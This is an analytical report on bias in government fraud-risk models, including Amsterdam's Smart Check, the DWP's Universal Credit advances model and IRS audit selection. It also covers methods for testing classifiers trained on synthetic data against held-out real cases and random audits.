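In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and the city found it 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before.

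Full-time parents who needed no investigation were already more likely than non-parents to be flagged, and the reweighting also widened this gap, which the city had not looked for. Because Smart Check had no column for nationality, the new weights could affect it only through items related to nationality. Some of those items may also have been related to having children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing errors between migrants and others would not guarantee fair treatment for narrower groups, such as migrant women, and that the remaining biases would be hard to detect.

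### What changed in the live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that it flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and that those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

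The extra flags probably came from the training file's high share of cases that needed investigation. If the true rate among applicants was 7 per cent, an applicant with a score of 0.56 had only about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation, using the earlier correction for a balanced file. A higher cut-off would have shortened the list.

The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it can't easily explain the result for women, because the city had not reweighted by sex and the corrected model still wrongly flagged more men in the earlier tests. Something about the new cases must also have mattered, perhaps different applicants or different standards among the staff who judged whether each flag was justified.

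Chance could also have contributed to the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 80 of them, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would mean 98 wrong flags. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The true number of wrong flags may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

The city's own evaluation, published on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, was more favourable. The city reported that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the reporters' finding of more investigations and almost the same success rate. Lighthouse Reports documented its account better, publishing the group totals and its code. It also pointed out that the model had completely replaced the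 old check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Some of the team had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

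A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project since March 2022. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other items in response to its objections, but did not cancel the pilot.

The process was still biased after the city stopped the pilot, because the city went back to using caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticized the decision for this reason. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city lists the model as out of use but still claims, based on tests before the pilot, that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

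### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since May 2022 to score requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model was trained on past claimants' data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. An employee reviews each high-risk request and decides whether to pay it.

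An internal analysis from February 2024, which the Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request, found significant disparities for every characteristic it examined (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). The department first published detailed figures in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred them and how often the employee then refused payment, which the department counts as a correct referral.

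| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model also referred claimants aged 66 or older 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were correct about a quarter as often. The older group made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, so the exact figures are unreliable.

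Whether the model treats non-UK nationals fairly depends on the measure. Their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, so the model looks fair by the measure that Amsterdam rejected. But non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often, and if their referrals were no more accurate, they were also wrongly referred at least 2.27 times as often, so the model would fail by the measure Amsterdam chose.

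DWP saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model in use. It cited the human review, a typical delay of one day for requests approved after a referral, and a success rate about three times that of random selection. It also argued that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high referral rate for a group doesn't mean its members commit more fraud. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why referrals of older people were so often wrong. The department accepted that the model worked less well for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

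DWP's test for the other groups was too lenient. The department treated the results for couples as a good sign because both ratios were below 1. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people and was right only a quarter as often, which suggests that it referred too many couples. The assessment does not cover race, sex or disability because too few of the people referred had answered the department's equality questions.

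In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry, satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards worked (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). Part of its evidence was classified. A model that leaves out nationality can still produce a disparity, as Amsterdam's first version did.

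In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were for each protected group. DWP replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no group figures (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). This answer does not rule out use of the advances model, which refers requests to an employee who decides on payment. By November, DWP was testing another model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)).

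### Sweden and Rotterdam

In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of a model that Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used to flag claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. The agency defended the system as lawful and would not disclose how it worked, saying this could help people evade it.

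Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to early 2022 to decide which benefit recipients to call in for an interview. The consultancy Accenture built the model, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). The city rebuilt it each year using the results of the latest investigations, so who was flagged by one version affected what the next version learned.

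Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and tested how its scores changed with a person's characteristics, a method that van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe. It found bias against women, parents and people who did not speak Dutch as their first language. These tests show what raised a person's score but, unlike the Amsterdam figures, not how many people in each group the city investigated without cause.

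Rotterdam told the reporters it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says the model did not use nationality, age or health, but the city had examined whether items such as language skills could be related to a person's origin. The city could not rule out bias and abandoned an improved version. The Pulitzer Center's article credits the 2023 investigation with forcing the city to suspend the system, but according to the register's dates, Rotterdam had stopped using it a year earlier.

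### Reweighting and synthetic data

No public evidence shows that any of these four models used synthetic data. Amsterdam, DWP and Rotterdam trained theirs on real past cases, while Försäkringskassan's secrecy makes its training data hard to check. The disparities therefore can't be attributed to a synthetic data generator.

Amsterdam's experience is still relevant to synthetic data, because reweighting data and generating it both change the mix of cases a classifier learns from. A city could get a similar balance by adding synthetic non-Western applicants whose applications needed no investigation. It still wouldn't know whether the new balance matched future applicants, and a correction that worked in tests could fail on them, as Amsterdam's did.

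Generating synthetic applicants adds another risk, because the generator also produces their assets, income and addresses. If their finances were unusually tidy, the classifier could learn to treat the untidy finances of real applicants as a warning sign.

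## Testing a model on held-out real cases

To avoid a surprise like Amsterdam's, an agency that plans to use synthetic data should first set aside real cases that neither the generator nor the classifier is trained on. It can then train matched classifiers on real and synthetic data, have each one flag cases from this held-out set, and compare the lists. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but no published study has run all of them on audit data.

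### Splitting by person and by time

A person's tax returns tend to look alike from year to year. A roofer who invents truck expenses in 2022 may well have done so in 2021, with the same trade, address and children on both returns. If one return is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the classifier can score well by matching the two, which won't help it classify returns from people who weren't in the training data. The agency should therefore put all of a person's returns in the same set, along with those of their spouse and anyone who claims the same child.

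Test cases should also come from a later period than training cases, because the agency will use the classifier on returns that nobody has filed yet. The split should account for the date of the audit result as well as the date of the return. If an audit of a 2022 return closed in 2024, its result would not have been available to train a classifier meant to choose cases in 2023.

Splitting the data by both person and year leaves many records unused. Suppose an agency has five years of returns, reserves a fifth of people for testing and tests only on the last year. It trains on 64 per cent of its records, tests on 4 per cent and leaves out the other 32 per cent, though it can use those when it trains the final version.

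The agency has to split its real cases into training and test data before it fits the generator. SMOTE, for example, creates each synthetic fraud from two real ones. If the agency runs it before splitting, one of those real frauds may end up in the test data while the synthetic near-copy stays in the training data. The classifier then gets credit for catching a fraud it has practically memorised. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, call this mistake widespread in applied research.

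The same kind of leak affects checks on the synthetic records themselves. A common check passes a synthetic fraud if the real record nearest to it is also a fraud. With SMOTE, that neighbour is often one of the two real frauds combined to make the synthetic one, so the synthetic record is nearly certain to pass. Hassanat and colleagues instead fitted each generator to half of the real records and looked for neighbours in the other half. On a set of card payments, 56 of 69 methods passed the usual check and 15 passed the corrected one.

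Real frauds failed the corrected check about as often as synthetic frauds from the best generators, because many real frauds look like honest cases. A synthetic fraud that fails may therefore still be realistic, so an agency should compare the failure rates of its synthetic and real frauds. It also needs enough real frauds to hold back. With 35, the check overstated the failure rate by 28 percentage points on one dataset and 53 on another, but with a few hundred the error was 2 points or less.

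The agency also needs a separate set of real cases for choosing a generator and adjusting the classifier. If it tried 70 generators on the final test cases and kept the best one, part of its score would be due to luck.

### Training matched classifiers

The agency should train one classifier on real data, one on synthetic data and one on both. All three should use the same algorithm, columns and amount of tuning. The generator should learn only from the real cases used to train the real-data classifier. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of synthetic data may come from extra real data.

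For a fair comparison, the real-data classifier should also be tuned. Its developers can give the few known frauds more weight in training or lower the cut-off, and neither requires a generator. Across 614 combinations of method, dataset and algorithm, Hassanat and colleagues found that adding synthetic cases raised F1 by a median of 0.06 but left AUC almost unchanged. The synthetic frauds had mostly raised scores for all cases without improving the ranking. On the card payments, only 3 of 75 methods beat the best simple alternative, and by at most 0.005 in F1.

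The agency should then train several versions of each classifier, so that it can tell changes in who gets flagged that are caused by the generator from those that occur whenever a classifier is retrained. For the real-data classifier, retraining with new random seeds is a good start. For the synthetic-data classifier, the agency should also retrain the generator each time.

Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, explain why one synthetic file is not enough. Real data D lead to a generator with settings θ, the generator produces a synthetic file S, and the analyst calculates a result T from that file. The uncertainty in T is

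p(T | D) = ∫∫ p(T | S) p(S | θ) p(θ | D) dS dθ.

Retraining a classifier on one file measures only the variation in the first term, and using a larger file reduces the chance error in the second. Neither measures the uncertainty in the third term, which arises because the same real data could have produced a generator with different settings.

Suppose an agency trains five generators, and the resulting classifiers have selection rate ratios of 1.10, 1.40, 0.90, 1.60 and 1.25. The average is 1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.92 to 1.58, so the agency can't rule out equal treatment. If it had only the fourth generator's data and retrained its classifier ten times, it might get ratios between 1.55 and 1.65 and feel sure it had found a large disparity. Bi and colleagues note that statistical corrections can also widen the intervals from synthetic data until they contain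 the true value nearly as often as they should.

Several synthetic files can also produce a better classifier than one. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar trained a classifier on each file and averaged the predictions. Across six datasets, two of them artificial, average AUC on real cases was 0.889 with one file and 0.920 with five, compared with 0.927 for a classifier trained on real data. However, five private files must split one privacy budget, so each contains more noise than a single file would.

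The same chance errors in the real sample affect all five generators. To measure their effect, the agency can repeatedly draw people at random from its training data, allowing repeats, and refit both kinds of classifier to each new sample.

It can then compare how much the flag lists overlap within each kind and between the two kinds. If the two kinds differ only in how much their lists vary, the overlap between kinds should fall between the two within-kind figures. If it is lower than both, the generator has probably changed which cases tend to be flagged.

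### Comparing lists at the real audit capacity

Every classifier should score the same held-out cases and flag the same share of them as the agency can audit. For example, if an agency receives 10 million returns and can audit 40,000, each classifier should flag 1,000 of 250,000 held-out returns. The agency can then calculate these measures, all but the first separately for each subgroup:

| Measure | Calculation | Audit results needed |
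|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Cases on both lists, divided by the length of one list | None |
| Selection rate ratio | One subgroup's flag rate divided by another's | None |
| Precision | Flagged frauds divided by flagged cases | For flagged cases |
| Missed fraud | Unflagged frauds divided by all frauds | For flagged and unflagged cases |
| Calibration | Predicted minus actual fraud rate, in bands of similar scores | For cases in every band |

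The first two measures need no audit results, so the agency can calculate them on every held-out return, including the great majority that nobody has audited. The last two need some randomly chosen audits, because past audits mostly cover cases that someone already found suspicious.

Precision and missed fraud help explain a change in the selection rate. If the generator has raised a subgroup's scores too far, precision usually falls and the agency misses less fraud. Blurred records can have the opposite effect, as in the earlier examples.

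The agency should set any score cut-off using real cases. In tests with chest scans, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the best cut-off was 0.24 on real validation images but 0.09 on synthetic test images. An agency that chose its cut-off using synthetic records could flag far more or far fewer cases than its staff can handle.

Calibration needs to be checked separately in each subgroup because one correction for everyone may not be enough. Hassanat and colleagues trained classifiers with added synthetic cases, then gave each one the best possible single adjustment to its log odds. On datasets where the two classes overlapped, 86 per cent of these classifiers still had larger calibration errors than the model trained without synthetic cases.

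### Auditing the cases on which the lists differ

Many cases on the new lists will have no audit result, so the agency may need to carry out some audits just to compare the classifiers. Suppose one classifier flags 4,000 returns, of which 30 per cent are fraudulent, and another flags 4,000, of which 35 per cent are. The agency doesn't know these rates and audits a random sample from each list. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none, it needs

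n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65] / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

audits from each list, or about 2,740 in total. The IRS could manage that, but Amsterdam's whole pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications.

Most of those audits would be wasted if the lists overlap. If 3,000 returns appear on both lists, they add the same number of frauds to each, so auditing them can't show which classifier is better. The whole difference of 200 frauds comes from the 1,000 returns that only the first classifier flagged and the 1,000 that only the second flagged. Those groups might contain 200 and 400 frauds. By the same formula, telling a fraud rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent takes about 80 audits from each group, or 160 in total.

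The agency should choose these cases at random and not tell examiners which classifier flagged each one. If examiners chose the returns that looked most suspicious, they would overestimate fraud in both groups, perhaps more in one than the other. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, active testing, which selects informative cases to label while keeping the estimate unbiased.

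The same 160 audits also help compare how many frauds each classifier misses. Both classifiers face the same number of frauds among the held-out cases, so the one that catches 200 more misses 200 fewer. But the audits can't show how many frauds both classifiers miss.

Predictions for the unaudited cases can make the estimates more precise. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe prediction-powered inference, which uses audited cases to correct a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts an average fraud rate of 42 per cent for all 1,000 returns in one group. For the 80 audited returns it predicts 45 per cent, but auditors find 40. The corrected estimate is 42 + (40 − 45), or 37 per cent. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, as long as the audited returns are chosen at random, but poor predictions can make it less precise than an estimate from the audits alone.

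Auditing the disagreements will not catch every unfair shift. In the earlier example of two subgroups, about 11 per cent of the 57 returns that joined the list were fraudulent, compared with 13 per cent of those that left. Telling those rates apart would take about 4,100 audits on each side, far more than the number of returns that joined or left. The agency would have to spot the shift from the selection rates, which require no audits.

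### When race is missing

An agency that doesn't record race can use names and addresses to estimate the probability b that each person is Black, as researchers did for the IRS. It should keep b as a probability and not round it to yes or no. If it counted everyone with b above 0.5 as Black, it would mislabel 45 of every 100 people with b = 0.55.

The agency can also use the two earlier estimates of the racial gap in audits to measure how a new classifier changes that gap. It replaces the audit outcome Y in the formulas with D, which is 1 if only the synthetic-data classifier flags a return, −1 if only the real-data classifier does, and 0 otherwise. The true change lies between the two estimates only if the earlier conditions also hold for D, and they may not. For instance, a generator might distort records from poor neighbourhoods and shift the scores of everyone who lives there, whatever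 their race. The agency would need some people's self-reported race to check whether the conditions hold.

Estimating race adds uncertainty as well as possible bias. Among EITC claimants, the lower estimate of the gap was about two-thirds of the upper one. That ratio, Var(b) / [b̄(1 − b̄)], is the share of the variation in race that the estimated probabilities, b, capture. An agency using the method behind the upper estimate would need roughly one and a half times as many cases for the same precision as if it knew everyone's race.

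Another approach is to join two datasets. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that knows its applicants' occupations but not their race, and a census table that gives both. They assume that race is unrelated to the bank's other columns once occupation is known, which lets them generate test records that include race. On three public datasets, fairness measures calculated from records generated this way were mostly close to the real ones, though the match was worse for age in a credit dataset.

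The researchers acknowledge that the problem has no unique solution without an assumption like this one. For audit selection, the assumption could hide most of the racial gap the agency is looking for. If race is assumed to be unrelated to everything else among roofers, Black and white roofers must have the same chance of an audit in the generated data. In the IRS study, income, family type and use of a tax preparer explained only about half a percentage point of the gap among EITC claimants, so a dataset joined on those three traits would show only that half point. Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work could calculate the range of results consistent with both datasets, which would show the uncertainty that a single figure hides.

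### Synthetic test cases for a tiny subgroup

Sometimes the held-out data contain too few members of a subgroup for a useful test. With 20 real cases, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose testing on synthetic cases instead. Their method, 3S, fits a generator to the whole real test set, produces many records for the small subgroup and measures the classifier on those.

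This process adds no new information about the subgroup, so any improvement has to come from the other test cases. If fraud looks similar in every subgroup, the generator can learn what it generally looks like from the majority and apply that to the minority, which reduces the random error. Across small groups defined by two traits, such as race and sex, performance estimates from the synthetic test cases were off by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for estimates from the real test cases alone.

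Members of the subgroup may hide income differently from the majority. If they do, a generator that relies on majority patterns will produce synthetic subgroup cases that contain the majority's kind of fraud. The classifier will catch these cases easily, so a test on them will make it appear to work well for the subgroup even though it misses the fraud its members actually commit.

*Can You Rely on Your Model?* includes a test in its appendix that shows how hard such errors are to predict. The researchers divided US census records by race and used their best generator to estimate a classifier's performance in each group. The estimate was off by 0.3 points for the largest group, 1 to 3 points for the three smallest, and 17.6 points for a group that made up 9 per cent of the data. Repeated runs gave almost the same error, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Estimates from two other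 generators were off by 16 to 38 points for every group.

The appendix also describes the method's limits. With fewer than about 10 real cases in a subgroup, the estimates had ranges 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers advise collecting more data. Adding synthetic cases had no benefit when there were already plenty of real ones.

The circularity is worse when the same generator supplies both the training and the test records, as it would if a contractor had only one synthetic file. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* reports that classifiers tested this way scored 0.841 on average, but only 0.738 on real data. The test also ranked algorithms wrongly, putting boosted trees first on a set of cancer records although logistic regression did best on real patients. Testing on files from other generators restored the correct ranking, so a contractor without real data should at least ask for several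 files.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar trade-off between noise and bias in chest scans. For subgroups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, estimates of the Matthews coefficient had an average error of 0.081 with synthetic images and 0.183 with real ones. For larger subgroups, real images were more accurate, with an average error of 0.070 compared with 0.178. The researchers warn that the subgroup size at which real images become more accurate depends on the image generator.

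Privacy noise can make tests on synthetic data too imprecise to detect important disparities. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that fairness measures on private synthetic data differed from those on real data by less than 0.1 on average, and treats this as good agreement. But for a difference in selection rates, 0.1 is 10 percentage points, at least three times the estimated racial gap in audit rates among EITC claimants.

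Hoang Thanh and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee, but it also depends on real cases. They divide the data into regions and prove that, with unlimited records,

true error ≥ error on synthetic data − Σ pᵢdᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of real records in region i, and dᵢ is the average difference between the classifier's errors on real and synthetic records there. Estimating dᵢ requires labelled real cases from that region. An agency that has none for a subgroup can't tell how much the guarantee is worth for that subgroup.

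An agency can first try out testing with synthetic records on a larger subgroup. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* describes a suitable design, which treats 20 per cent of a subgroup's real records as the whole test set. It then compares estimates from those few records and from synthetic ones with the result on a large set of real records. Even if the synthetic records give the closer estimate, the method may fail in a tiny subgroup with its own kind of fraud. Synthetic test cases are therefore safer for deciding which subgroup needs more real audits than for declaring that a classifier treats that subgroup fairly.

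## Random audits, missing labels and monitoring after launch

Testing on held-out real cases can also mislead, because an agency knows the outcome only for returns that someone chose to audit. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. If past examiners concentrated on one subgroup, their choices affect the training file, any synthetic copy of it and the test file. A classifier can then score well just by matching the examiners' choices.

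### How one subgroup comes to look more fraudulent

Suppose subgroups A and B each file 10,000 returns, including 200 fraudulent ones, and the scores in both groups follow the same bell curve as in the earlier example. The agency can audit 600 returns. Out of habit, it audits the 500 highest-scoring returns from A and the 100 highest-scoring from B, and finds about 52 frauds in A and 18 in B. The fraud rates a developer sees in these records depend on how the unaudited returns are handled.

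| Treatment of unaudited returns | Apparent fraud rate in A | Apparent fraud rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as honest | 0.52% | 0.18% |
| Left out | 10% | 18% |
| True rate among all returns | 2% | 2% |

Counting unaudited returns as honest makes A look nearly three times as fraudulent as B. Leaving them out makes B look worse, because the agency audited only B's most suspicious returns.

Leaving unaudited returns out of the training data is usually safer. If a classifier's inputs include every item the agency used to pick its audits, it can correct for differences between audited and unaudited returns, since two returns with the same items are equally likely to be fraudulent whether or not anyone audited them. This correction fails if examiners also acted on information missing from the file, such as a tip from a neighbour. The classifier's predictions are also guesses for kinds of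 return that nobody has audited.

If the developer counts unaudited returns as honest, the error can grow with each retraining. A classifier retrained on these labels might raise A's scores to match the apparent difference. The next 600 audits would then include 556 returns from A and 44 from B, and would find 55 frauds in A and 10 in B. After another retraining, the agency would audit 594 returns from A and 6 from B. It would then catch about 60 frauds a year, compared with 70 at the start and 76 if it had divided its audits equally.

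A generator fitted to the first year's file would learn the same false difference and could repeat it in millions of records. A classifier trained on those records would put A's log odds about 1.0 too high relative to B's, five times the shift in the earlier example of two subgroups.

Testing on held-out cases from the same file would not reveal the problem. The file labels 182 of B's 200 frauds as honest, so a better classifier that flagged them would appear to be raising false alarms.

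### Random audits

The solution is to audit some returns at random, whatever their scores. The IRS does this through the National Research Program. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) describes how the agency drew its samples for tax years 2017 and 2019. Staff divided individual returns into 88 groups by features such as income and business activity, and set a sampling rate for each group. A program then gave every return a random number between 0 and 1 and selected the return if its number was no higher than its group's rate.

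Every return had some chance of selection, but for 2017 the chances ranged from 1 in 58,692 in the largest stratum to 1 in 138 in a stratum of 46,630 returns. The IRS samples high-income returns more heavily, partly because there are fewer of them.

Unequal chances cause no bias as long as the agency knows them. If yᵢ is the unreported tax found on return i and rᵢ is that return's chance of selection, an unbiased estimate of the national total is

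Σ yᵢ / rᵢ.

At the 2017 sampling rates, a $1,000 error on a return from the largest stratum adds $58.7 million to the estimate, while the same error in the most heavily sampled stratum adds $138,000. A developer training a classifier or generator on random audits needs to use the same weights, or rich taxpayers will be heavily overrepresented in the training data.

The samples have shrunk a great deal, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024).

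| Tax year | Approximate number of returns |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 | 12,800 |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000, half of them chosen with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500, chosen with AI |
| 2021 | 4,000, chosen with AI |

For 2017 and 2019, the IRS drew more than 10,900 returns and then found that it lacked the staff to audit them all. It cut each sample to 4,000 with a second random draw. Because the seed determines a computer's random draw, anyone who can try several seeds can look for one that selects a particular person. The IRS had not recorded the new seeds before the second draw. A news report that the audits might not have been random led TIGTA to investigate. It confirmed that the original draws were random and found no misconduct, but it could not rule out that someone had picked the later seeds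 to keep particular taxpayers in the sample. An agency can avoid this doubt by recording its seed, or having an outsider choose it, before drawing the sample.

Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. If 2 per cent of returns are fraudulent, 49 of every 50 random audits fall on someone who is not a fraudster, and NRP audits are unusually thorough. But even the larger samples of 2007 to 2014 included only about one in every 11,000 individual returns. An agency that never audits at random may burden more honest people through poor selection without knowing it.

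### Evasion that examiners miss

A random sample avoids bias in who gets audited, but examiners can still miss hidden income. To allow for this, the IRS uses detection controlled estimation, which compares the results of examiners with different skills and experience and estimates what the weaker ones missed. For tax years 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost each year through individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion.

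The adjustment was larger for sole proprietors, such as self-employed roofers. It raised the estimate of missing tax on their income from $34 billion to $80 billion, which implies that examiners found about 43 per cent of it, compared with about 56 per cent for all other individual under-reporting. A classifier trained on the amounts examiners found would therefore underestimate sole proprietors' missing tax by about a quarter relative to everyone else's. A generator would copy the error, and a test on held-out random audits would not detect it because their labels contain the same error.

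IRS officials told GAO that the adjustment could be too low, because the method can't detect evasion that every examiner misses, or too high, because it may treat some examiners' wrong findings as the standard for the rest. They can't easily check by sending a second examiner, since the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with more than $30 million in income and generally identified different issues than the usual NRP examiners did. Some high-income evasion may therefore be missing from both the labels and the adjustment.

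### Using AI to choose the random sample

The IRS began redesigning the NRP with tax year 2019. Models now predict each return's risk of error and the likely change in tax, and the agency uses the predictions to draw two samples.

The general sample contains 1,500 returns. The IRS groups returns by how much an audit might reveal about kinds of error that are new or not recently seen in the NRP, then draws at random within each group. Every return still has a chance of selection, so this sample can represent the whole population. The other sample, of 2,500 returns, is weighted towards those for which the models predict a large change in tax. It may produce more revenue and more examples of high-income evasion, but it has the weakness of ordinary audits, because the models' existing predictions determine where the agency looks.

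Declining resources cut the random sample from 14,200 returns for 2015 to 4,000 for 2018, before the redesign began. The redesign left only 1,500 returns in the general sample. The loss is greatest for small subgroups. The older samples included more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, while the redesigned one has included fewer than 500.

That makes it much harder to repeat the research on racial disparity. Elzayn and colleagues estimated a gap of 11 percentage points between Black and other claimants in how often they wrongly claimed a dependant. With 2,500 EITC returns, a fifth of them from Black claimants, the typical chance error in that gap would be about 2 points. With 500 returns it would be nearly 5, even if the IRS knew everyone's race and had sampled all claimants equally. At 1,500 random audits a year, the IRS would need 48 years to collect as many as the study used.

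The IRS hopes to fill the gaps by combining results from NRP and ordinary audits. This could work if the agency can correct for how it chose the ordinary audits, but otherwise it would bring selective labels back into the one dataset designed to avoid them.

The agency stopped using the old sampling method after 2019, before it had evaluated the new one. It planned to compare the methods partly by their no-change rates and average tax adjustments. Those measures favour a sample that finds more errors, but the general sample is mainly meant to show how common errors are. GAO also found that the technical documents were too incomplete for an analyst to use them to run the models.

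### Getting revenue and estimates from the same audits

An agency can combine its random audits with those meant to raise money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023) worked with the IRS on a method for doing this, described in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. It gives every return a known chance of audit, with a higher chance where a model expects more unpaid tax. The agency can then weight the results as in the formula above. On IRS data, the method found about as much unpaid tax as the approaches the researchers compared it with, and it also gave an unbiased estimate for the whole population.

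Auditing low-risk returns at random can reduce the number of frauds an agency finds. For example, an agency has 10,000 returns, 200 of them fraudulent, and can audit 300. Its model places 1,000 returns in a high-risk group that contains 120 of the frauds. The agency randomly audits 250 returns from this group and 50 from the other 9,000. The 250 audits find about 30 frauds, each representing four in the high-risk group. The other 50 audits will probably find none, but would have found about six in the high-risk group.

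The estimate is also unstable. Each fraud found among the 50 adds 180 to the estimated total, which is about 120 if the audits find none and 300 if they find one. The estimate is right on average over many years but badly wrong in almost any single year.

Prediction-powered inference, the method from the previous section that uses audited cases to correct a model's predictions, can reduce this noise. If the predictions are well calibrated and explain a share R² of the variation in outcomes, n random audits give about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) audits would without the predictions. With an R² of 0.5, the IRS's 1,500 audits would be equivalent to about 3,000. An R² of 0.1 is more realistic for something as rare as fraud, and would make them equivalent to fewer than 1,700.

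Calculating the same correction separately for each subgroup can show whether a classifier trained on synthetic data overestimates the risk of one of them. In the earlier example, a faulty generator led the classifier to expect 2.44 per cent of the smaller subgroup's returns to be fraudulent when the true rate was 2 per cent. The agency would need about 7,900 random audits in the subgroup, nearly twice the whole NRP sample for 2021, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that overestimate. Predictions of ordinary tax errors are far easier to check. If the true error rate were 30 per cent and the classifier overestimated it by the same proportion, about 380 audits would be enough.

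Ordinary audits can't replace the random ones in this calculation. They would measure the model's error on suspicious returns, which may be quite different from its error on the rest.

### Learning from audit results

The IRS trained its newer selection models on tax returns without audit results, so selective labels can't have affected the training, but the training also can't correct the models' mistakes. In May 2025, TIGTA recommended that the IRS use the results of completed audits to monitor and refine the models.

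For the model that recommends three issues on an individual return, TIGTA suggested dropping any issue that consistently leads to no adjustment and adding issues that the model had not picked but examiners had repeatedly pursued with success. This is sensible, and the issues that examiners add themselves would provide some evidence of what the model missed. But examiners will add only issues that look promising to them. If the model doesn't pick a certain deduction and examiners don't suspect it, nobody will check it and the records will contain no evidence against it.

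Audit results also take a long time to arrive. For tax year 2021, examiners could start work on the model's cases in October 2022, and most of the audits were still open when the model ran for the last time in February 2023. IRS managers said that audits ending without a change tend to close sooner. If the agency used only the early results, good recommendations would look unproductive, and it might drop them. It should wait until nearly all the audits in a batch have closed, although audits of larger companies and partnerships take more than a year on average.

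TIGTA also found that the IRS had tested its models before launch but lacked adequate ways to check them afterwards. These tests included pilots with random samples, which can give representative results, and trials on historical audits, which have all the problems of selective labels. The IRS could not readily show that its AI models had improved its audits. It agreed to set up monitoring, subject to staffing and new guidance from the Treasury.

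### Running a new model without acting on it

Before relying on a new classifier, an agency can run it in the background, which is called shadow running. The existing system still chooses the audits while the new one scores the same incoming returns, and staff compare the two lists. Taxpayers are unaffected, and the agency sees how the classifier handles this year's returns, including their missing entries and late corrections. Amsterdam's pilot did not allow this comparison because the new model had replaced the old check.

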